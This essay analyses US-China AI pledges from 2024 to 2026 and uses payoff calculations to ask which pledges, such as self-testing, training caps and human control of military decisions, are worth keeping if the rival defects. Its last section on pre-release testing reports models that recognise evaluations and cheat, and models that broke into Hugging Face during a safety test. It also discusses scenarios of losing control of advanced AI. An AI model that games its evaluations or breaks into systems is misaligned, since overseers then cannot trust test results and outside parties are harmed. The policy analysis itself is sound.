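# AI commitments that are worth keeping even if the rival defects

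## What Washington and Beijing have promised on AI so far

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each regards the other as its main rival in the field. Since 2024, their governments have promised each other that they will discuss the dangers of AI, set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents, and keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these promises is a treaty, and none includes a published right to inspect the other side's laboratories. Each government therefore has to consider that the other may secretly break its word.

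Suppose both governments promise to have their developers test every powerful new model, before release, for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. American companies run the tests, but two years later an American intelligence agency learns that Chinese companies never did. Officials in Washington will be angry and will trust the next Chinese promise less, but they probably won't wish that American companies had skipped the tests. The tests showed what American models could do in the hands of a terrorist, which was worth knowing whatever went on in China.

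The promise could instead have been a cap on the computing power that either side may use to train a model. If American companies had stayed under the cap for two years while Chinese companies secretly trained larger models, the officials would have had good reason for regret, because the United States would have given up ground and got nothing in return.

Keeping a pledge is *compliance*, and breaking it, openly or in secret, is *defection*. *Unilateral compliance* means keeping a pledge while the other party does not. A *no-regret pledge* leaves a party that keeps it no worse off than if it had broken it, even if the rival defects. The usual example is testing one's own models. Washington may be worse off when Beijing cheats than when Beijing is honest, but the pledge can still be no-regret as long as cheating in return would not have helped Washington. A *hard commitment*, such as the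 cap on training, puts a party at a disadvantage if it complies alone, so it depends on the rival's compliance.

The official record is short, and much of it consists of single sentences in summit statements.

### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's Foreign Ministry. The two sides published separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The Americans said they had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry. No second round followed before Biden left office.

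Six months after Geneva, on 16 November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the leaders attached no procedure for checking compliance.

AI returned to the agenda when President Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic, an American AI company, had recently built a model called Mythos that exposed serious security holes in widely used software. Banks were hurrying to repair their systems, and officials feared what criminals or terrorists might do with such a tool. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported during the summit that the two countries would set up a "protocol" of best practices to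 keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act for a government. The report drew on a CNBC interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead. He spoke of writing American practices and values into the arrangement and then spreading them to the rest of the world.

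There has been little sign of the protocol since. Two months later, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) described the result of the Beijing summit more loosely, as an agreement to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. By then, former American officials were defending those talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and weak points. The two governments did not mention a protocol or non-state actors in the sentences on AI that they published in September.

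### The Washington summit of September 2026

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations. They had already held AI talks in Geneva more than two years earlier, outside that mechanism. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the new dialogue in New York, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Responsibility for the AI talks had thus moved from diplomats and security officials to the two men who run the tariff talks.

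Xi was in Washington that same week on a state visit. Late on Friday 25 September the White House published its list of outcomes in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, published a Chinese version the next day. Each text covers AI in three sentences, and the two versions match closely enough to suggest that officials negotiated them together. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) has the American wording, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side.

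| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
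| Incidents | agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. Since September 2026, the Trump administration's official name for AI in general has been "super intelligence", or SI. In older technical writing, "superintelligence" meant a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the administration's term covers even an ordinary chatbot. The Korea Times reported that Trump prefers the new term because the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake".

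The White House went further and announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes that claim to the White House alone, and Chinese usage does not support it. The State Council used "AI" throughout its version, and a few days later the Foreign Ministry referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The SI Dialogue and the AI Dialogue are the same forum.

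The other differences are small. The American deadline, "by November", would have allowed an earlier meeting, while the Chinese text specified November. Both governments called the November session the "next" exchange, which makes sense if they counted the conversation in New York as the first.

Neither text describes how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that day that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Some commentators had already likened it to the Cold War "red telephone". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also promised to speed up separate work on crisis communications between their armed forces, and China's Foreign Ministry added that they would sign a memorandum on it.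 Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the new emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the calm between the two countries outlast the personal warmth between their leaders.

Trump was less enthusiastic about anything beyond the channel. At the time of the summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

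### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

For some weeks nobody would give a date for the November exchange. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the Dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent Chinese department", according to Wallstreetcn's (华尔街见闻) *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The reporter treated the first meeting as still to come, which shows how loosely people were counting the meetings.

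Bessent gave the fullest account of what the Americans wanted. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group in New York, that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the Dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists sharing testing methods and a direct alert channel among the Dialogue's aims. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a longer version of the same story, quotes Bessent. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping human judgment in command, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He was describing American expectations to an American audience. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,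 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as due, and the two governments had not made public who would staff the channel.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and covered tariffs, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan as well as AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the technology's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua does not present this as something the two leaders agreed. It does record a general agreement to draw up an action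 plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a second version of the Xinhua report, differs from the first in several places, including two that concern AI. It uses "security risks" where the first uses "safety risks"; Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. It also includes a line in which Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", the American term, a few paragraphs after Xi refers to "AI".

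Bessent's version was considerably stronger. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. According to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans would take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", then in the same sentence that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first wording would cover even a single drone choosing a target, but the later ones might not. Without a published text, we can't tell which version Xi accepted, if he accepted any, so it is hard even to begin judging whether the pledge would be worth keeping alone.

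Whether the November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. The two presidents did talk about AI in Shenzhen, and the Korea Times had suggested in September that "next exchange" referred to that meeting. On this reading, the exchange happened and produced Xi's sentence and Bessent's claim. The exchange may instead have been meant as a working session of the Dialogue, with officials comparing test methods as Bessent had described. Neither version of the Xinhua report nor the Reuters account of Bessent's interview mentions such a session. In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether one had met, and no list of reportable incidents or shared testing practice was known to have come from one. The presidents' next chance to announce something is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

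The Dialogue and the incident channel are the only promises from 2026 that both governments announced in parallel. Bessent is the only source for the protocol on non-state actors and the agreement on military decisions. Xi publicly called for human control of AI in general, and Bessent listed it among the topics for discussion, but neither government has published a joint commitment to it. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is still the only human-control pledge that both sides put in writing.

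### Chip controls over the same weeks

Meanwhile, Washington tightened its export controls, the rules that decide which advanced chips American companies may sell abroad. In May it had been loosening them. Lawder noted that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, the second most powerful AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took steps to restrict China's access further. The new measures extend to data centres in third countries, where Chinese firms can rent computing power they cannot buy. The H200 remained the most advanced chip China could obtain under licence.

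Ng reported that the restrictions had caused new friction before the two presidents met, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named them among the strains on the improving relationship. Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used for cyberattacks, and that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

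## How to test whether a pledge is worth keeping if the rival breaks it

By separating the agreement on military decisions from competition, Bessent implied that the United States could safely keep it whatever China did. A short calculation is enough to check such a claim about any pledge. It assumes that the rival is cheating and compares what the country gets by keeping its word with what it would get by cheating too.

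### The calculation

The country's own benefit, *b*, is whatever good the promised act does at home even though the rival isn't doing the same. The direct cost, *k*, covers money, staff and computing time. The competitive loss, *r*, is the ground that the country gives up to the cheating rival by complying alone. If cheating in return counts as zero, the pledge passes when

*b* − *k* − *r* ≥ 0.

*r* should include only losses that the United States could have avoided by cheating, such as customers who went to a Chinese company while an American model was waiting for its test results. If Chinese companies secretly skip their tests and one of their models helps a terrorist cell attack an American city, that harm doesn't count, because it would have been just as great if American companies had skipped their tests too.

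The calculation also leaves out the embarrassment of being caught breaking the pledge. Fear of exposure gives a government another reason to comply, but a pledge that passes the test without counting that fear is worth keeping even if no one would detect a violation.

The numbers below are illustrative, on an arbitrary scale.

| Pledge | Own benefit *b* | Direct cost *k* | Competitive loss *r* | Result |
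|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one's own models | 10 | 2 | 1 | +7 |
| Staying under a training cap | 6 | 3 | 15 | −12 |

Most of the benefit of testing goes to the country that does it, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability can deal with it before release. Testing takes some staff time and causes a short delay. The cap also has some domestic benefit, since slower training gives safety researchers time to catch up and makes a domestic laboratory less likely to lose control of something it has built. But the cap leaves chips idle while the rival trains larger models, which it may turn into commercial or military strength.

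Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so it helps to ask how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the result. Self-testing fails only if *r* rises from 1 to more than 8, which would take very long tests in a very fast race. The cap passes only if *r* falls from 15 to 3 or less.

### Dominant strategies, harmony and the prisoner's dilemma

A full comparison also needs the case in which the rival complies. Suppose that Chinese testing is worth 4 to the United States, because fewer dangerous models reach criminals, and that Chinese restraint under a cap is worth 6. Suppose that neither side loses ground when both comply, and that when only one complies, the cheater gains whatever ground the other loses. The payoffs to the United States are as follows, again with illustrative numbers.

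| | China keeps the pledge | China breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| United States tests its models | 12 | 7 |
| United States skips the tests | 5 | 0 |
| United States stays under the cap | 9 | −12 |
| United States exceeds the cap | 21 | 0 |

Testing scores 7 points higher than skipping the tests in both columns. Complying is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best choice for a party whatever the other does. If China cheats, the United States loses 5 points that it couldn't win back by cheating too.

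With the cap, cheating is the dominant strategy because it is better by 12 points in both columns. If China reasons the same way, both countries exceed the cap and end up with 0, although each would have had 9 if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984), a classic study of how states cooperate, tells the story behind the name. A prosecutor questions two suspects separately. If neither confesses, each spends thirty days in prison, and if both confess, each gets a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner gets five years. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by confessing, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

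Keohane used the word *harmony* for situations like the testing pledge, in which each party follows its own interest without regard for the other and the result happens to serve the other's goals as well. "Where harmony reigns, cooperation is unnecessary", he wrote, because nobody has to change course. He reserved "cooperation" for cases in which governments adjust their policies to avoid a conflict. By his definition, two countries that would both test their models anyway are not cooperating when they test them, even if they have signed a pledge to do so.

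Keohane also thought harmony was rare in world politics, and his main example was free trade. Two friendly countries both gain from it, but some industries lose from foreign competition and press their governments for protection, and the governments often give in. AI testing has a similar problem inside each country. The developer pays for the tests and bears the delay, while the benefit of preventing an attack is spread over the whole population. Testing can be worth +7 to the United States and still be negative for the company that does it. A government may therefore need to compel its own companies to keep a pledge that is plainly in the national interest.

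### Whether a training cap could ever pass

The −12 depends on what one believes about the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model it as a prisoner's dilemma in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma instead. They argue that a race to build an AI far more capable than people would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the system, so states that put survival first should prefer mutual restraint to a chance of winning.

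If they are right, an agreement on a cap becomes much easier to reach, because neither side wants to cheat on a partner that complies. But the cap would still fail the test, because in a trust dilemma a country wants to hold back only as long as its rival does, and would regret holding back alone. A no-regret cap has to be the better choice even when the rival is racing ahead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards a vastly superhuman AI or to pause for safety. In the model, if the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that the system escapes control, with ruinous results for both states. The paper sets the value of winning safely at 1 and works out how large the harm from that disaster would have to be, on the same scale, for a state to choose to pause.

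In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with little doubt about what it takes to win, the formulas imply that a government would pause alongside its rival only if it believed losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the rival is racing, that threshold rises to about 8.9. Someone who thinks losing control would cause human extinction may well believe it is that bad, but a government that expects a serious but survivable accident won't.

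If one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale, it should pause alone once the harm reaches about 1.4, while the state behind should do so only above 16. A pause in this model just slows a country down, so a leader that pauses still has a better-than-even chance of winning, but the state behind has almost no chance unless it races. The same restraint could therefore be no-regret for Washington and a hard commitment for Beijing, or the reverse if China took the lead.

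In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan reaches a less favourable result for a country pausing alone. He gives racing against a rival that also races a value of 1.0, and pausing while the rival advances a value of 0.6. Pausing alone halves the chance of catastrophe, from 40 to 20 per cent, and saves the expense of development, benefits together worth 0.8. It also gives up the country's share of control over the technology, which is worth 1.2. The net result is −0.4, which is the gap between the two options, so pausing alone fails the test. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. With his other numbers unchanged, pausing alone would pass only if the country valued survival three times as highly, or control a third less.

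His work also shows that *r* takes time to build up. In his main scenario, a rival six months behind gets about four fifths of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less to learn from it and needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. A leader could probably keep to a cap alone for a few weeks without losing much, but it could not do so for the two years in the example of the secretly broken cap.

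In these models, a cap is still a hard commitment for any government that cares strongly about staying ahead and thinks a loss of control unlikely or survivable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Persuading a government that the danger is real can therefore strengthen a cap more than any clause in the agreement, because it raises *b*.

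### The cost of promising

So far the calculation has covered only the pledged action. A country can test its models without promising to, and promising has the added disadvantage that the country loses its freedom to stop.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that today's tests will become useless within a few years, perhaps because models learn to recognise them, and that having to continue them would then lower the score by 10 points. Promising to continue the tests lowers the score by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average, so self-testing falls from +7 to +5, still comfortably above zero. The same deduction would take a measure that scored only +1 without a promise down to −1 with one, and a sensible government would adopt that measure without pledging to continue it.

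How much a pledge restricts a country depends largely on its wording. A pledge to "test new models for the ability to help build biological weapons" lets the country replace a bad test with a better one, while a pledge to run a particular set of questions doesn't. An expiry date or a yearly review also makes a pledge less restrictive. Proof that the rival has cheated does too, because it gives a government a justification for leaving, so the pledge restricts a country most when it suspects cheating but can't prove it.

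The distinction also helps explain Trump's reluctance in September to add new guardrails. A president can think American companies should test their models and still refuse to give Beijing a say in when they may stop testing.

### When the rival gains more

A government may turn down a measure it accepts is good for it because the measure is even better for its rival. This worry is about *relative gains*, meaning what a party gains compared with its rival. Keohane touched on it when he noted that governments want some goods, such as high status, that only count in comparison with others. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco made it the centre of his criticism of writers like Keohane, who were hopeful about international institutions. He argued that they had misunderstood why states without a common government are so unwilling to cooperate. A state's partner may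 later use what it gained from cooperating to threaten that state.

The test can include the worry by multiplying the rival's gain by a weight, *w*, and subtracting the result from the government's own gain. At *w* = 0 a government cares only about its own result, and at *w* = 1 it cares only about the gap. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that American laboratories publish their methods for testing models. This is worth 5 to the United States because foreign models become safer, and 8 to China because its laboratories had weaker methods to begin with. At *w* = 0.5 the measure scores 5 − 4 = +1, and at *w* = 0.8 it scores 5 − 6.4 = −1.4. The score is zero at *w* = 0.625, so two officials who agree on every fact about the measure could still disagree about whether to take it if their weights fall on either side of that value.

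The only rival gain that matters for a no-regret pledge is what the rival gets from the keeper's compliance. Whatever China would have gained by testing its own models is irrelevant, because the test assumes that China is cheating. If American testing also makes China somewhat safer, and that is worth 3 to Beijing, self-testing still scores 7 − 0.8 × 3 = +4.6 for a government with the higher weight. The value of *r* already includes ground lost in the race, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

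*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the objection much further. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus the rival's capability, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient" that plays the same role as *w*. In this model, if safety work slows progress at all, each country cuts it to the bare minimum, and both end up with less safety than would be best for the world. A two-week test would count as a sacrifice, because the formula has no term for the attack that the test might prevent. The formula may describe how some officials think about military competition, but it poorly describes a government that also has to answer for what happens in its own cities.

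How much weight the relative-gains objection deserves depends on what the rival gains. If American testing keeps a terrorist from causing a pandemic, it saves many Chinese lives, but Beijing could do little with that benefit to put pressure on Washington. Beijing could more easily gain an advantage from a technique that helps Chinese engineers build stronger models, or from a detailed list of what American models can do. The objection is a reason to look hard at what a pledge requires a country to hand over, but a much weaker reason to give up protections that also make the rival safer.

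### How much checking each pledge needs

A country that keeps a pledge for its own reasons has little need to verify that its rival is complying, because it would keep the pledge either way. The United States may still want to know whether China tests its models, since testing affects how dangerous those models are, and American intelligence agencies will presumably try to find out. But American companies should test their own models even if the agencies fail.

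Arthur Stein made a similar point in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982). Some arrangements between states only require everyone to settle on the same convention, and these are self-enforcing. Others require each state to give up something it would prefer to do alone, and these need more formal mechanisms.

Outside penalties can even do harm if a pledge doesn't need them. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite studies of private contracts suggesting that such penalties can displace the parties' own reasons for complying. They think the same might happen between states. The evidence comes from individuals, so it is only suggestive, but it counts against attaching sanctions to a promise that both sides would keep anyway.

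A training cap is at the other extreme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the United States and China might check one. Inspectors would first visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none could be removed unnoticed. Each data centre would then keep a register of what its chips were used for. Inspectors could check the register by rerunning some of the work in a computing facility that both countries trusted. Finally, each data centre would have to show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

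Small sites make a cap harder to verify. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many locations, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips might together carry out training that a cap forbids. A government that wanted to cheat would probably use this method, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips at once if both governments let them in, but Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most other verification methods still needed years of research.

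The checks also have to work quickly. In Gan's model, a country that secretly breaks a mutual pause earns 3.2 if it gets away with it and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and resumes the race, compared with 2.5 for complying. With those payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, a risk few defence ministries would be comfortable with.

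Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so violations become harder to catch in time. A rival that would have needed twelve months to catch up at the start would need fewer than nine after a year and fewer than six after two, which leaves inspectors less than half the original time to find a violation. Given Gan's figures for the cost of monitoring, the two countries would no longer find the agreement worthwhile after about nineteen months.

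Good verification makes a cap less risky. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about building such checks into chips, explains that cheating is worth less when the cheater has less time to build a large lead before the other side responds. In the illustrative numbers, a country that complies alone for two years loses 12 points. If it detects the cheating after three months, and all the gains and losses build up evenly, it loses 1.5. The cap still doesn't pass the test, but a country could survive the mistake.

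### Human control over military decisions

Promises to keep people in charge of military force are hard to classify because the same words can cover very different decisions. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement covers only the use of nuclear weapons, while Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting extends to military action in general.

Nuclear launch is the easier case. A government that let a computer order a launch could be destroyed as a result of one computer error. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket flames. Petrov's presence protected the Soviet Union as much as the United States, and it would have done so even if the Americans had handed their launch decisions to a machine. The benefit *b* is enormous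 and doesn't depend on the rival.

The competitive loss is small as long as a country can retaliate after being hit. American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so a president can take ten minutes to think without losing the ability to respond. A country with fewer or more vulnerable weapons has more to fear from delay. Soviet leaders worried that a first strike would kill them before they could give an order, so they built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation, but they still left the last step to officers in a bunker. China has a smaller arsenal than the United States, so *r* may be somewhat higher in Beijing than in Washington, but it would have to be very high to outweigh the danger of an accidental nuclear war.

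In conventional combat, a machine's owner can usually survive its mistakes, and delay can do far more harm. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so since the 1980s warships have carried guns that can detect one and fire without waiting for an operator. If every drone needs a person to approve its targets, the number of trained people limits how many drones can fight at once, and an enemy can stop them by jamming the radio link. Human approval still does some good, since a person may notice that a target is a school or a friendly unit. But if the rival drops the requirement and its drones react faster, *r* could easily be larger than *b*.

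*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations, presents limits on autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If both accept limits, they stay roughly equal. Each country's worst outcome in the scenario is to accept limits alone, because it fears that "their swarms will outmatch our piloted aircraft and manned air defenses". The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence about real forces, but a general would make the same argument to a president considering signing. That argument is hard to dismiss until someone knows how much the speed of autonomous weapons matters.

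As AsiaOne reported it, Bessent's remark about competition applied only to the launch of a "major military operation", the least demanding of the wordings he used that day. For this promise, he is right that competition hardly matters. Governments plan major operations over days or weeks, and a president or a general approves them in any case. The approval takes minutes, so *k* and *r* are close to zero, and it protects a country from being drawn into a war by its own software.

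The narrower pledge passes the test easily because it changes little. A general could approve an offensive on Monday, let thousands of drones choose their own targets for the rest of the week, and still keep the pledge, because a human was involved in launching the operation. Bessent's broader wording, which covered "any military decisions", would forbid this. It might also forbid the automatic guns on ships, unless the sailor who switches them on counts as taking part. The broader promise would be a hard commitment and unusually difficult to check. Inspectors can count chips, but whether a drone waits for permission depends on its software, which its owner can change overnight.

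American military plans give some idea of which promise Washington could keep. On 30 September, five days after the summit in Washington, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo followed on 30 November, ten days after Bessent's interview. The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he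 already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law.

The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems "while winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost the United States. Hegseth compared the idea to the battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in armour. Unmanned weapons can still have human operators, and the mission statement doesn't require the new systems to choose targets alone. But the plan depends on numbers, and a force that needed one trained person for every drone would lose much of the saving, so the pressure to automate more decisions will grow as the force does.

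None of this breaks the narrow promise, because a country can set up an autonomous warfare command and still have a person approve every major operation. Competition makes the broad promise much harder to reconcile with such a command, since the United States is building these forces to beat an opponent. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Until they define "major" and "involved", each government can say it is keeping the pledge while building weapons that the other would regard as a violation.

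## Testing one's own models before release

In the calculation, a commitment to test one's own models was worth keeping by a comfortable margin even if the rival defects, but the numbers were invented. Real tests cost from a few thousand dollars to millions, and a developer that finds something dangerous then faces a far more expensive decision.

### How an evaluation works

A *safety evaluation* tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. Testers start with a specific danger, then ask who might want to cause the harm and what those people couldn't do without help. The checklist in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, and models that act on their own or scheme against the people running them. It also covers skill at AI research, because a model that speeds up research could soon lead to dangerous abilities that nobody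 has tested for.

Testers then need tasks that approximate a real attack. Exam questions are easy to use, but a model that answers them well may still be of little help in a laboratory. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, describes a more realistic method. Novices attempt a simulation of an attack's main steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the results. If 10 per cent succeed without the model and 30 per cent with it, the model has tripled a novice's chances.

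The next step is *elicitation*, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A criminal who fails once will try again with better instructions, so a tester who asks only once learns little. Testers give the model many attempts, connect it to scaffolding (software that lets it plan and use tools), and may train it further on similar tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to take account of the tools and scaffolding that an attacker could find at the time.

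The developer also sets a threshold, the test result at which it will treat the model as dangerous. It should do this before it sees any results, because a company with a launch date can usually find reasons to accept a worrying score. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares developers' policies. In these policies, developers promise to protect a model's files against theft and add measures against misuse when the model approaches a threshold. They also set conditions for halting development and release if those measures aren't enough.

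The checklist allows a developer to use easier tests at first, as long as it is running thorough ones by the time a model becomes dangerous. For example, a model that can't answer textbook questions doesn't need a trial with novices.

Passing a pre-release test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a model that behaves well when it notices the test may behave differently with customers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), said that models were cheating more and learning to recognise when someone was evaluating them.

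### What the developer's country gains

The clearest recent example of testing that brought benefits at home is Mythos, a model that exposed security holes in widely used software. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it wouldn't release Mythos to the public, and instead let selected organisations use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the scheme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. The participants could repair their systems even though no Chinese institution took part and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

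Tests can also prevent accidents, which are likely to happen in America, since American developers run their models on American networks and sell them to American companies. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own. Hugging Face is a company whose website developers use to share models. Testers therefore need secure computers as well as good test questions. Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, warning that a badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal testing. If he is right, a pledge to test "before release" sets the deadline too late.

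Testing also gives early warning, because the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls quickly. Ben Cottier's talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reported that it was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At those rates, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost between about $1 and $111 in a year. An expensive test can therefore show banks and hospitals what ordinary criminals will soon be able to afford.

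If anything, that warning is more useful when the rival's companies skip their tests, because nobody else will provide it. American testers can also examine many of the rival's models themselves. METR evaluated two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 without the company's involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Testers can do this only after release, and only for models that outsiders can access.

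### What testing costs

Routine tests are cheap. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project, using nine models and nine sets of tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or less than $2 an attempt. But a single run of one demanding test on a leading model can cost $2,829, and in another project the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the set-up.

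Tests for serious dangers cost more. Cottier put thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year. One reason is that good tasks are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs a testing company called EquiStamp, told Axios that a hard cybersecurity test would require him to buy information about unpublished software flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million.

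Estimates of staff time are rougher. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), an older memo on proposed European rules, assumed that five people would need three months for each model, including paperwork as well as tests. Reporting alone takes less time. The official estimate for a proposed American reporting rule was 333 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time, according to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*. AEI also asked three chatbots, and their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, which mostly shows how uncertain the figure is. Outside testing can cost a developer even less in cash, since METR takes no payment and companies supply only access and computing.

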